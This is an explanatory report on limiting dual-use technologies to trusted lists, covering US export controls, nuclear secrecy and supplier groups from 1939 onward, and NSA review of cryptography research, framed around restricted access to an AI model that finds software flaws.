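# Restricting Dual-Use Technology to Trusted Lists: Nuclear, Biological and Encryption Precedents and AI Models That Find Software Flaws

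## What it means to restrict a dual-use technology to a trusted list

A dual-use technology has both legitimate civilian uses and military or criminal ones. Enriched uranium can fuel a power station or a bomb, and encryption can protect a bank's customers or a smuggler's messages. Governments and institutions have often tried to restrict such technologies to a trusted list, a defined set of people, organisations or countries allowed to have what others may not. Some lists have no planned end, while others begin a staged release, in which whoever controls the technology widens access in steps, usually from vetted users to the public.

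Trusted lists are now also used in software security, where a tool that finds flaws can help defenders repair them and attackers break in. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), the AI company Anthropic gave some fifty organisations access to one such tool, the AI model Claude Mythos Preview, and withheld it from the public. Restricting access is meant to give approved users a head start, meaning the time between their getting a capability and others getting an equivalent, so that they can repair flaws. The repairs must be ready before the head start ends. They must also reach people who were never on the list, and according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing*, millions of organisations and developers are vulnerable to cyberattack.

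### From flaw to attack to repair

A vulnerability is a software flaw that lets someone make a program do what its owner forbids. An exploit is the working code or method that takes advantage of the flaw, and a patch is a software change that removes it. For example, a popular front-door lock might spring open if someone lifts the handle while turning any key halfway. The defect is the vulnerability, and lifting the handle while turning the key is the exploit. If the maker learns of the defect and offers every customer a free redesigned cylinder, the new cylinder is the patch.

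Householders who fit the new lock cylinder are safe. Those who don't may be worse off than before the announcement, because a burglar can now buy the new cylinder, compare it with the old one and work out what the maker changed. Attackers do the same with software by comparing a program before and after its update.

Security specialists call a flaw a zero-day while its developer does not know of it and an n-day once it is public. N-days take much less time and money to research, which gives attackers good reason to use them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Time to Exploit Plummets as N-Day Flaws Dominate* reports a count by the security firm Flashpoint in which n-days make up over 80% of the flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. In a separate database kept by another firm, VulnCheck, attackers struck before disclosure in nearly 30% of cases, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Day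 Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure*. The two figures differ somewhat, but in both counts most exploited flaws were already public. VulnCheck also found attackers using flaws more than four years after disclosure, chiefly in developer tools, network devices and hardware.

Installing patches is the slow part of fixing software flaws. IT Brief New Zealand's *Qualys warns attackers exploit flaws before disclosure* (2026) reports that 63% of critical flaws were still open after seven days in 2025, based on the security company Qualys's study of more than a billion records from over 10,000 organisations. Attackers are also exploiting more of the new flaws. The security firm Rapid7 (2026) confirmed attacks on 146 newly disclosed serious vulnerabilities in 2025, up from 71 the year before.

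In a hypothetical case, approved users receive a flaw-finding tool on day 0, and outsiders get an equivalent on day 180. The approved users find a flaw on day 30, and the developer publishes a patch on day 90. A bank that installs the patch on day 91 benefits greatly. A hospital that installs it on day 200 is at greater risk from day 90, because attackers can learn about the flaw from the patch, and the trusted list does nothing to speed up the hospital's installation. The head start therefore has to cover finding, repairing and installing, but the people on the list usually control only the first two.

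### Four things a controller can hold back

Controls on technology differ a good deal according to what the controller is trying to keep from others.

| What the controller holds back | Can a recipient copy it? | Can the controller count it? | Can the controller withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A material, such as enriched uranium | No, unless it is alive | Yes, by weight or volume | Future deliveries only |
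| A machine, such as a chip-making tool | Only by building another | Yes, one by one | Partly, by refusing parts and servicing |
| Knowledge, such as a design or source code | Yes, at almost no cost | No | No |
| Access to a service, such as a hosted program | No, but the results can be kept | Yes, by account and by request | Yes, at once |

Living material does not fit neatly in the first row. Export-control lists put biological agents next to the chemicals used to make weapons, but a laboratory that receives a vial of bacteria can grow more, so an inventory of vials is a poor measure of how much exists.

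Materials and machines give a controller the most power when they form a chokepoint, which is a scarce material, machine or service that users cannot do without and the controller can withhold. Knowledge is seldom a chokepoint because anyone who has it can easily share it. A controller therefore has to restrict knowledge before it spreads. One method is prepublication review, in which researchers show their work to an authority before publishing it, because the law requires it or because they have agreed to.

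Services are in one respect the easiest of the four to control, because the provider never hands over the technology itself. But closing a user's account does not take back what the user has already learned, such as a vulnerability found with a hosted tool.

### The machinery of export control

Most practical experience with trusted lists comes from export control, the legal requirement to get permission before sending goods, software or knowledge abroad. The United States has two main sets of export control rules. Under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the State Department licenses the export of items on the US Munitions List. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), usually called the dual-use rules. BIS's *“Dual use” and other types of items subject to the EAR* explains that the EAR also cover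 purely civilian items and some military ones that do not warrant control under ITAR.

Two international groups have tried to align national export rules. The United States and its allies formed the Coordinating Committee (CoCom) in 1949 to coordinate their restrictions on exports to the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe, and its 17 members closed it on 31 March 1994. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, started work in 1996 and now has 42 member states, including Russia. They agree by consensus on common lists of munitions and dual-use goods. Each government decides its own transfers, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *About Us*, and Fergusson, Kerr and Casey (2021) point out in *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* that members have no authority to block one another's sales.

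The US Export Administration Regulations include a control list that gives each item a classification number, a description and a reason for control. An exporter looks up the item and the destination to see whether the sale needs a licence. If it does, the exporter applies to the Bureau of Industry and Security, which has nine days to decide the case, return it, ask for more information or refer it to other departments. The Departments of State, Defense and Energy may all review the application, and a department that makes no recommendation within 30 days is treated as having no objection. Disagreements between departments go up through three interagency bodies. The whole process should finish within 90 days, but certain events pause the count, and an appeal to the President has no deadline.

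How long this takes in practice is in dispute. BIS's *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2025* gives an average of 62 days for the roughly 30,500 applications that the bureau processed in calendar 2025, and calls that expeditious. In a July letter to the bureau, the Senate Banking Committee (2026) compared the 62 days with 38 in 2023 and blamed the current leadership. The bureau's figure for 2024 was 60 days, so most of the slowdown came before 2025. But the average covers only applications that BIS finished processing, so it would not include the routine applications held indefinitely, reports of which the letter also cites.

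Governments reduce the licensing burden with trusted lists of their own. A licence exception is a standing permission to export to listed destinations or users without an individual licence. One such exception, the Strategic Trade Authorization, sorts friendly countries into two tiers and allows more kinds of goods to be exported to the first tier than to the second. The exporter must tell the foreign recipient how each item is classified, and the recipient must sign a statement acknowledging the conditions.

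A related scheme lists individual companies as validated end users, which may receive eligible goods under a general authorisation. The Korean chipmakers Samsung and SK Hynix had this status for their plants in China for some years. *Export Authorizations Expanded for Chinese Facilities of Korean Companies*, by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, describes the permission at its widest as covering nearly everything under the EAR, with the main exception being extreme ultraviolet equipment, used to print the finest patterns on chips. BIS's *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2025) then removed both firms' plants from the list, along with one registered under Intel's name. The bureau now describes the earlier arrangement as a loophole. A company can evidently lose its place on a trusted list because of policy as well as its own conduct,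 and removal stops later shipments but does not recover machines already delivered.

Restricting goods to trusted buyers means little unless the goods stay where the exporter said they would. Officials therefore visit some end users, the people or organisations that finally receive and use a controlled item, often through several intermediaries. BIS completed 1,840 such checks in 73 countries in fiscal 2025, only 54 of them before shipment. The total is about one check for every seventeen licence applications, and the share of all exports checked is even smaller because many need no licence.

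The State Department runs a similar programme for arms, and its results are less reassuring. It closed more than 350 cases in fiscal 2025 and judged 27% of them unfavourable, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Defense Export Checks Find Compliance Improvements*. The most common reason was a refusal to cooperate. In nine cases officials could not confirm that the foreign party existed. The department uses a watch list of some 295,000 names to pick out transactions for possible checking, so the 27% rate cannot be applied to all arms exports. Still, the results show that a name on an application is weak evidence of who will hold the goods.

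People can carry knowledge across a border, so US law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as a "deemed export". It requires a licence if sending the same technology to that person's home country would require one. A university laboratory or software company may therefore need a licence to share controlled technology with its own foreign staff. BIS's *Guidelines for Preparing Export License Applications Involving Foreign Persons* (2024) specifies that the rule covers source code, which programmers can read, but not object code, which machines run. In 2019 BIS reviewed 1,320 deemed-export applications, about 4% of its total, and Fergusson and colleagues report that about 44% of these concerned Chinese nationals.

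An older dispute over export controls bears directly on the head start. Since 1969 Congress has directed officials to consider "foreign availability", which exists when a buyer can get a comparable product from a non-US source in sufficient quantity to make the control ineffective. In that case American firms lose sales and the adversary still gets a comparable product. Officials replied that the American product was often better and that the difference was worth protecting. Company representatives told a House committee in 1969 that this difference was what won them the business, and that if they waited until foreign rivals had caught up, they would have lost the market for good. The American lead is most valuable to the seller when it is widest, which is also when withholding the product does the most to keep it from an adversary.

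### Holding a model's weights and using it through a server

An AI model can fall into either of the last two rows of the table, depending on how its developer distributes it. A model's weights are the numbers that make up the trained model. They are stored in a file that is easy to copy, and anyone who has the file can run the model. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the file, run it on private machines, alter it and pass it on, and the developer cannot recall it.

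Most people instead use the leading models by sending requests to a company's servers, where the model runs, and receiving only the answers. The company can record who asked for what, refuse some requests and close accounts, so a trusted list for a hosted model is effectively a set of accounts. The company can enforce this list as long as nobody steals the model's weights and no outsider trains an equivalent model.

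US export law developed around shipments and fits this second arrangement poorly. In 2014 BIS advised that letting customers run a program in the cloud, without downloading it, is not an export of software. The law firm Latham & Watkins, in *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026), warns that such opinions are specific to their facts, and this one concerned ordinary commercial software. By the same reasoning, though, sending controlled model weights abroad would be an export, while answering a foreign customer's questions from a server in Virginia would not. Similarly, under a 2016 rule, and subject to conditions, sending encrypted technology abroad becomes an export only when someone provides the means to decrypt it.

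The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, would let BIS require licences for remote use of controlled items where that use could pose a serious risk to national security. Its sponsors were thinking mainly of Chinese developers renting time on American chips, but the Senate version also names the training of AI models capable of offensive cyber operations. The bill was still moving through Congress on 30 July, when the law firm Freshfields published *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026).

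### Five questions for every case

Attempts to restrict uranium, cipher research, virus samples and AI models can be compared by asking the same questions about each one, even though the restricted items have little in common.

1. **What did the controller withhold?** It may have been a material, a machine, knowledge or access to a service, and a control that suits one of these can fail completely with another.
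2. **Whom did it admit?** This includes who drew up the list, by what test, and which legitimate users it left out.
3. **How long did the head start last?** The clock stops when the first outsider has an equivalent, whether by theft, by purchase from another country or by independent work.
4. **What leaked?** Members of the list can pass things on, and so can the controller's own staff. A patch or a published result can also give away what it was meant to protect.
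5. **What did the restriction cost?** Delay and lost sales are the easiest costs to measure. Research that nobody did is harder to count, as is the harm to people who went without protection because they were not on the list.

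## Nuclear technology: secrecy, supplier groups and approved countries

Since the 1930s, people have tried to restrict nuclear knowledge, and later nuclear materials and machines, to those they trusted. The first to try were a handful of physicists, who acted before any government took much interest.

### The physicists' own censorship, 1939–1940

Reactors and atomic bombs both depend on a chain reaction, in which a neutron splits a nucleus, releasing more neutrons that split further nuclei. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard had worried about such a reaction since 1933, before anyone knew of an element that could sustain one. Weart's *Scientists with a secret*, a 1976 history that draws on the participants' papers and interviews, reports that Szilard took out a patent and persuaded the British government to keep it secret. In 1935 he proposed what was effectively a trusted list, with experimenters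 sharing dangerous results only with nuclear physicists in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries. Leading British physicists thought his chain reaction was unworkable and secrecy was alien to science.

In January 1939 Szilard, by then in New York, learned that chemists and physicists in Europe had discovered fission, the splitting of uranium. He asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep fission work secret, and Fermi answered "Nuts!" On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, whose group in Paris was likely to try the same experiments. According to Szilard's recollections in *The Intellectual Migration*, he proposed that the physicists of England, France and America discuss the matter privately and publish nothing if fission turned out to release neutrons. The letter said a telegram might follow. None came for weeks, and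 the French assumed Szilard had dropped the idea. In March they reported in *Nature* that fission does release neutrons.

The Columbia group had found the same thing and asked the journal *Physical Review* to delay its papers. On 31 March Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris with a fuller plan. Authors would still send papers to journals to establish who was first, but the journals would delay printing them. Meanwhile, manuscripts would go to cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark. Two prominent British physicists promised support, and Niels Bohr went along, although he doubted that anyone could keep important results from military experts.

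Joliot-Curie replied that the proposal was very reasonable but came too late. When Szilard pressed him, he said he would publish. Weart gives several reasons. Joliot-Curie believed in open science, and he needed to publish first in order to raise money for reactor research. His group found it hard to believe that everyone would keep a pact whose visible promoters were two refugees with marginal positions at the Columbia laboratory. They also expected papers that circulated in four countries to reach Germany and the Soviet Union anyway. A mistaken American press release, which credited the neutron discovery to a laboratory in Washington, made it look as if the secret was already out. Smyth, in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the US government's official account of the bomb project, blames a letter in the *Physical Review* instead.

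The French group's refusal alone defeated a plan that nearly everyone else on the list had accepted. On 22 April 1939 the group published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). Physicists in Britain and Germany wrote to their governments about uranium, and both governments started official research programmes.

American physicists then began to withhold papers one at a time. Szilard withheld his reactor calculations in February 1940. In May, at Szilard's urging, Louis Turner of Princeton delayed a paper predicting that neutrons would turn ordinary uranium into a new fissionable element, plutonium. Weart calls the paper the prescription for the easiest route to a bomb. But on 15 June the *Physical Review* printed a letter from two Berkeley physicists who had observed the first step of that route. They had not seen the connection with fission, and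 scientists cannot be relied on to withhold a result they do not know is dangerous.

Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin, who headed a subcommittee of the National Research Council, asked journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them. Smyth dates the proposal to April 1940, and Weart to about the beginning of June. Breit's committee circulated the papers by mail for comment, released the harmless ones and kept the rest for a limited number of researchers. He told authors that he expected to publish their work eventually, with its original date and an acknowledgement of their public spirit. Szilard had wanted to go further and pay young physicists extra, because they gave up the most by not publishing.

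The editors agreed, and within weeks American fission research had disappeared from print. No law required this prepublication review, which began a year and a half before the United States entered the war. American cryptographers accepted voluntary review of their work four decades later. The fission review worked partly because France was falling. Ernest Lawrence of Berkeley told Breit that he would have opposed any such procedure six months earlier.

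Outsiders could notice the silence, though. TIME reported that the *Physical Review* now appeared once a month instead of twice, for lack of new research that was not secret. The bookseller Ptak quotes a claim that the lack of any American response to a Soviet discovery helped convince the Soviets that the Americans were building a bomb. The evidence for this claim is thin, and Ptak suggests the Nazi-Soviet pact as another reason for the Americans' silence.

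### The unpublished graphite measurement

The best-known argument that this secrecy mattered concerns graphite. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. In the spring of 1940 Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson measured carbon's neutron absorption and found it very low, so graphite, a form of carbon, looked usable. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the result, and Fermi lost his temper. George Pegram, the senior physicist at Columbia, eventually asked Fermi to keep it secret, and he did.

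German physicists measured a much higher figure themselves and turned to heavy water, but never had enough of it. Weart concluded that publishing the American figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024) reanalysed the measurements and translated the German reports in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*. They disputed the popular story that a mistake by the physicist Walther Bothe kept Germany from building a reactor, but their findings also weaken Weart's argument.

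Physicists express neutron absorption as a cross section, the effective target area that a nucleus presents to a neutron, measured here in millibarns. A German calculation set the absorption limit for a carbon moderator at 7.8 millibarns. In January 1941 Bothe and Peter Jensen measured 9.2 for the best graphite that German industry made in quantity. They subtracted the estimated effect of impurities and got 7.5, give or take 1, for carbon itself. The modern value for pure carbon is about 3.2.

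Bothe used too low a value for how often carbon scatters neutrons, which inflated his result by about a fifth. Correcting this error still leaves the German graphite at 7.7. The rest of the excess came mainly from boron, which absorbs neutrons so strongly that a few parts per million matter. The German graphite had impurities equivalent to 6.6 parts per million of boron, while the American samples ranged from 1.4 to 3.4. Bothe was therefore right that the graphite he had was unsuitable, although he was wrong about carbon itself.

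His colleagues soon knew the reason, because Wilhelm Hanle detected the boron within months. The German army's review of February 1942 took the boron into account and still rejected graphite, because the army thought it practically impossible to make purer carbon. Germany had lost its supply of American petroleum coke, the best raw material, in January 1940, and its steel industry was short of every kind of coke. The Americans succeeded only after they found exceptionally pure coke from a Pennsylvania oil company and the government commandeered the largest graphite manufacturer's capacity.

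If Fermi had published in 1940, Bothe would have had good reason to blame impurities in the graphite rather than the carbon itself. German chemists might then have looked for purer material sooner, but they would still have lacked the coke to make it. Weart's suggestion remains possible, but the coke shortage is enough to explain the German decision without American secrecy.

Withholding Fermi's figure may have misled allies more than enemies. Neither the British nor the French physicists who fled to England in 1940 had it. The French were committed to heavy water, and Weart reports that the British followed their lead and regarded carbon as an unlikely choice.

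### Restricted Data and the exclusion of Britain

After the war, Congress put nuclear secrecy into law with the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. The act created a civilian Atomic Energy Commission and made it the owner of all fissionable material in the United States and of every plant that could make enough for a bomb. Private citizens could not export fissionable material. The Commission could distribute small amounts for research and medicine, but never enough for a weapon, and had to recall them from anyone who ignored its safety standards.

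The Act controlled information through a category called Restricted Data, which covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material and using that material for power, except what the Commission decided it could safely release. Most government secrets become secret when an official classifies them, but Restricted Data is "born classified", meaning that it is legally secret as soon as it exists. This applies even to a bomb design that a private citizen works out at home.

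The Act allowed the United States to share information on industrial uses with other countries once there were "effective and enforceable safeguards" against military use. No such safeguards existed in 1946, so the Act cut off even Britain, whose scientists had worked on the bomb at Los Alamos under a wartime agreement. While Congress was debating the bill, news broke that Alan Nunn May, a British physicist working in Canada, had passed secrets to the Soviet Union.

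The Soviet Union, the main target of the secrecy, tested a bomb in August 1949, four years after the first American test. Klaus Fuchs, another member of the British contingent, had given the Soviets the plutonium design while he was at Los Alamos. Britain, an ally that the secrecy had also excluded, tested its own bomb in October 1952, three years after the Soviet Union.

The exclusion had some justification, because Fuchs and Nunn May had both entered the project from the British side and a shorter list would have meant fewer leaks. But Fuchs handed over the plutonium design in 1945, and nothing Congress did in 1946 could undo that. The exclusion probably delayed the British bomb, with no clear benefit to the United States, and it certainly forced Britain to pay for research and plants that the United States already had.

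The 1954 Act replaced the first one and kept the ban on exchanging Restricted Data with other nations, but allowed exceptions under section 144, as the *Excerpts from the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, as Amended* show. In 1958 Congress widened that section to let the United States share weapon design information with allies that had already made substantial progress on their own. Britain regained access because it had built its own nuclear weapons while excluded, and the two governments signed an agreement that July. A weapons laboratory in California later helped Britain equip its submarine missiles with warheads.

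### How long the design stayed secret

By the early 1960s, American officials wanted to know whether a country without access to secrets could design a nuclear bomb. The Livermore laboratory in California tested this in the Nth Country Experiment. The National Security Archive (2025), a research group in Washington, has published the parts of the records that the government has declassified.

In the spring of 1964 Livermore assigned two physicists with new doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design a weapon with a militarily significant yield using only open literature and unclassified computing support. Robert Selden joined in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. The committee supervising them communicated only in writing so that its members' facial expressions could not give away answers.

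They chose a plutonium implosion bomb, in which explosives squeeze a sphere of plutonium until it can sustain a chain reaction. They knew a simpler uranium bomb of the Hiroshima type would have taken much less time. They finished the design in December 1966, after about three person-years of work, and it was tested on paper the following April. James Frank, the weapons designer who edited the report, later told them it would have made "a pretty impressive bang". According to Dobson, its yield would have been of the same order as the Hiroshima bomb's. The weapon would have been too big for a missile but small enough for an aircraft or a lorry.

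Nobody built the bomb. The censors removed most of the technical conclusions from the released report and much of a critique by two reviewers, F. S. Eby and L. S. Germain. The Nuclear Museum notes that some experts doubt the designers' confidence. Frank did not think that any three physicists could have done it, since these three were in the top quarter of American PhDs. They also knew from the start that a bomb was possible, which the wartime scientists did not. Even so, the experiment is strong evidence that by 1967 secrecy about the basic design would not have stopped a country with a few good physicists.

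The hydrogen bomb was harder to design, and Dobson and Selden saw no way to produce a credible design without a test. Yet in 1979 a freelance journalist, Howard Morland, pieced together its central idea from public sources, interviews and visits to weapons plants, and the magazine *The Progressive* prepared to print his findings. The government sued under the 1954 Act, which provides for injunctions as well as criminal penalties. In March a federal judge in Wisconsin barred publication, which American courts almost never do.

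The injunction lasted six months. Researchers for the defence found a report with sensitive weapons information on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library, where it had ended up by mistake. In September a Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter from Charles Hansen, a computer programmer, that contained much of the same information as Morland's article. The government dropped the case, and the magazine published in November. No appeal court decided whether the government may treat a citizen's own deductions as born classified.

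The lawsuit had publicly confirmed that Morland was broadly right. A court can stop one magazine from publishing, but its order doesn't prevent someone else from doing the same reading and reaching the same conclusions. Secrecy had kept the idea out of print for more than 25 years after the first hydrogen bomb test, but by 1979 the Soviet Union, Britain, China and France all had hydrogen bombs.

### Why enrichment and reprocessing are the chokepoint

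The Nth Country team also estimated what its bomb would cost, and the main expense was plutonium. Three physicists had designed the bomb, but making 50 kilograms of plutonium would take several hundred staff, 100 tons of uranium fuel, and a 200-megawatt reactor and processing plants that would cost about $60 million to build and $10 million a year to run. The National Security Archive still regards access to fissile material as the most significant barrier to the spread of nuclear weapons.

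Fissile material for a bomb can come from enriching uranium or from reprocessing, the chemical separation of plutonium from used reactor fuel. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% of the fissile isotope uranium-235. An enrichment plant raises that share to between 3 and 5% for most power reactors, and to around 90% for weapons. Modern plants use centrifuges, which spin uranium gas at great speed to separate the lighter atoms from the heavier, and a plant that makes reactor fuel can go on to make bomb material. Enrichment and reprocessing both have civilian uses, so regulators cannot simply ban them, but both need specialised equipment that is hard to make and that few firms sell.

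### The supplier groups

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, bars its members from exporting nuclear material, or equipment "especially designed or prepared" for making it, to states without nuclear weapons unless safeguards apply. Safeguards are the inspections and accounting that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that nobody diverts material to weapons. The treaty did not define the equipment, so fifteen supplier states met in Vienna between 1971 and 1974 to define it, under a Swiss professor, Claude Zangger.

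The NPT Briefing Book's *Export Controls* (2026), a collection of official documents, includes the Zangger Committee's own account of its history. The committee's members call their list of items the "trigger list" because exporting anything on it triggers a demand for safeguards. A buyer outside the NPT must promise not to use the item for weapons, to accept inspections on it, and not to pass it on to another country outside the NPT without the same conditions. These rules become legally binding only when each member writes them into national law.

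In May 1974, months before the committee published its list, India exploded a nuclear device using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Seven supplier countries, including the Soviet Union, began meeting in London the next year and became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The group could include France, which was then outside the NPT. In guidelines published in 1978, it asked exporters to take particular care with enrichment and reprocessing. The group was then inactive until 1991.

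The Nuclear Suppliers Group became active again after the 1991 Gulf War, when inspectors found that Iraq, a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, had run a secret weapons programme. Iraq had bought industrial goods that were on no nuclear list and used them to make equipment that was. In 1992 the group responded with a second list, for dual-use items. To stop suppliers from undercutting one another, it also agreed that a member that refuses a sale tells the rest, and that they consult it before approving a similar one. Members also stopped supplying trigger-list items to any state without nuclear weapons unless that state accepted inspections on all its nuclear activities, instead of only on the imported item.

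India had weapons and would not join the treaty, so it could not meet that condition. In September 2008 the group nevertheless agreed to let members sell to India's civilian nuclear programme. India had promised to separate its civilian plants from its military ones, open the civilian ones to inspection, tighten its export controls and continue its moratorium on testing. Supporters could fairly say that this put more of India's plants under inspection. It also let the country whose test had prompted the group's creation buy from its members while keeping its weapons. India got many of the list's benefits after showing that it could manage without the list, as Britain had fifty years earlier.

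### The Khan network

The worst leak of enrichment technology came through a man with legitimate access to it. In 1972, Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, joined a Dutch engineering firm that was a subcontractor for Urenco, a British, Dutch and West German enrichment company. There he saw Urenco's centrifuge designs. He returned to Pakistan at the end of 1975 with copies of designs and the names of suppliers, and was soon running the country's enrichment programme.

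Besides the drawings, Khan needed components and machine tools, which Pakistan had to buy from European and other firms. It did so for years because many of the items were not on any control list or the sellers' governments did not look closely at the sales. The Zangger Committee added details on centrifuge equipment to its list in February 1984, eight years after Khan had left the Netherlands. Pakistan could probably have built a bomb by the late 1980s, and it tested several in 1998.

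Khan also became a supplier. His network sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea, and Libya also received a weapon design. The network had some parts made in Malaysia, which was outside the supplier groups. In October 2003 American and allied authorities diverted a ship carrying such parts to Libya, and in February 2004 Khan confessed on Pakistani television. That year the Nuclear Suppliers Group adopted a "catch-all" rule, under which governments should be able to stop exports of unlisted items that may be meant for a weapons programme.

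One insider's access had thus created a second source of supply outside all the existing lists, but a barrier remained. Libya spent years and a great deal of money on Khan's equipment and still had no working enrichment plant when it gave up the programme in December 2003. Frank had made a similar point when he presented the Nth Country results, arguing that stolen blueprints convey some facts but that understanding is much harder to transfer.

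### Approved countries and the supplier regime in 2026

The United States also keeps a list of countries for nuclear know-how. Under a regulation called Part 810, American firms need the Energy Secretary's permission to give foreigners nuclear technology or technical help, and the Secretary can give it in advance for a whole country. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Assistance to Foreign Atomic Energy Activities* (2015) was the first full revision of the rules since 1986. According to *Department of Energy Issues Final Rule*, by the law firm Steptoe, the main change was that the regulation now lists the countries for which firms do not need specific permission, instead of those for which they do. Any country that officials have not considered is therefore off the list by default. The department kept the requirement for case-by-case approval for Russia, India and China, even though India had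 received an exemption from the suppliers' rule in 2008.

The U.S. Department of Energy's *Assistance to Foreign Atomic Energy Activities* (2025) added the Philippines and Singapore to the list of approved destinations. Thailand followed in April 2026, bringing the total to 51, according to the U.S. Department of Energy (2026), which presents the addition as a way for American companies to win new markets. Exporters must still report what they send to these destinations. Small firms told the department that a first application to export anywhere else takes up to 40 hours of legal help. This expense is considerable for a small company that licenses engineering software, though modest for a reactor builder.

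The international groups change their rules more slowly. The Nuclear Suppliers Group (2026) has 48 member governments, which must all agree before it can change its guidelines, and the Zangger Committee has 39. The Nuclear Suppliers Group publishes changes to its lists every year but sends them to the IAEA for official publication only every third year, and each government chooses whether to act on the annual publication or wait for the official one. Changes agreed in 2023 were officially published on 21 April 2026. The only 2025 change that the group highlighted adjusted the temperature range for turboexpanders, which are machines that cool gas. Speaking for the group's chair, Tropepi (2026) reported in *Statement by Ambassador Francisco Tropepi* that a five-year review of enrichment technology had ended in 2024 with no change to the rules on enrichment exports.

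A list that is updated slowly can work for centrifuges because the machines and the firms that make them also change slowly. Members can also be generous with approvals. The group says that few NPT members have ever been refused, and that nearly all refusals have concerned states with nuclear programmes outside inspection. That is the suppliers' view, and some buyers seem to disagree, since treaty conferences have repeatedly asked suppliers not to hamper peaceful nuclear development. The record of refusals also leaves out buyers who never applied because they expected to be turned down.

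### Nine nuclear states instead of twenty

In March 1963, when there were four nuclear powers, President Kennedy warned that there might be 15 or 20 by the 1970s. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute now counts nine, according to Mint's *India expands nuclear arsenal to 190, deployed 12 warheads in 2026* (2026). They are the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. South Africa built six weapons and dismantled them.

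The gap between twenty and nine does not measure what export controls achieved. Kennedy was describing a danger while arguing for a nuclear test ban treaty, and he could not know how many countries would want a bomb. Most countries have never tried to build one. West Germany and Japan both acquired their own enrichment plants, so a lack of equipment cannot explain why neither built a bomb. American protection, treaty commitments, inspections and domestic opinion are better explanations. South Africa could make its own bomb material but gave up its weapons when its political situation changed.

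Several pressures at once stopped other countries. South Korea arranged to buy a reprocessing plant from France in the 1970s, but the sale collapsed in 1976 after the United States objected. France withheld the plant, and South Korea's dependence on American protection made the objection so effective. Inspections also have limits. Iraq ran its secret programme while under inspection, and the IAEA has strengthened its methods since 1997.

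Supply controls have had their clearest effect on states that wanted a bomb and had to import the means to build it. Pakistan needed more than a decade to build one even with Khan's designs, and Libya never did. North Korea succeeded with a reactor and a reprocessing plant that it built itself. The controls have mostly delayed determined governments and raised their costs. The delay was useful when, for example, an ally applied pressure or the government changed its mind in the meantime.

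## Review of cryptography research by the US National Security Agency, 1977-1981 and 2026

Enriching uranium takes a plant, but breaking a cipher may take only a computer and someone who can do the mathematics. Cryptography, the study of how to keep messages secret and prove who sent them, therefore has no chokepoint. The US National Security Agency (NSA), which deciphers foreign communications and protects the government's own, has still tried twice to control what civilian researchers do with cryptography. It faced a small number of academics in the late 1970s and now, in 2026, faces the companies that train the leading AI models.

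### The Meyer letter and the secrecy orders

Until the mid-1970s, the NSA did most of the serious American work on ciphers, in secret. Then universities took up the subject. In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, which publishes journals and runs conferences in the field. He warned that its activities in cryptography might breach the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, because foreigners could read or hear controlled technical data. Meyer wrote as an ordinary member of the institute, but reporters soon found that he worked for the NSA.

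The agency said he had written the letter on his own initiative, and the Senate intelligence committee reached the same conclusion in 1978. The letter still changed what researchers did. At a symposium in October 1977, Martin Hellman of Stanford presented two graduate students' papers while they stood beside him, because Stanford's lawyer thought the university could defend a professor more easily than a student. Researchers at MIT stopped mailing copies of a paper on a new cipher, which thousands of people had requested, and resumed in December. Nobody was prosecuted. In May 1978 Justice Department lawyers advised the White House that using the arms rules to license the publication of private researchers' cryptographic ideas would be unconstitutional.

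Patent law gave the government a more direct power. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the Patent Office can order inventors to keep an invention secret if a defence agency thinks disclosure would harm national security. In April 1978 it sent such orders to George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee who had designed a cipher device, and to Carl Nicolai, who had invented a voice scrambler with three partners. Either man could have gone to prison for discussing his own invention. Davida's chancellor, Werner Baum, protested publicly, and the government withdrew Davida's order in June. Nicolai took his case to the press, and his order lasted until October.

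### Voluntary review from 1981

The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, then tried persuasion. At the agency's request, the American Council on Education, which represents universities, set up a Public Cryptography Study Group in 1980. Baum was a co-chair, and the members included Hellman, Davida, delegates from mathematical and computing societies, and the NSA's general counsel. The group considered legally required review, but in February 1981 it recommended a trial of voluntary review.

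Under this plan, authors would send manuscripts on cryptography to the NSA before publishing them. The agency would reply promptly, and if it wanted changes or a delay, it would explain why as far as secrecy allowed. An author who disagreed could appeal to a five-member committee. The NSA's director would choose two members, and the president's science adviser would choose three. The committee could only advise, and the author would remain free to publish.

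Davida dissented. He argued that the agency had not shown that publication did any harm, and that restraints would hold back research that businesses and private citizens needed to protect their data. He thought the NSA should do its job by staying ahead of everyone else.

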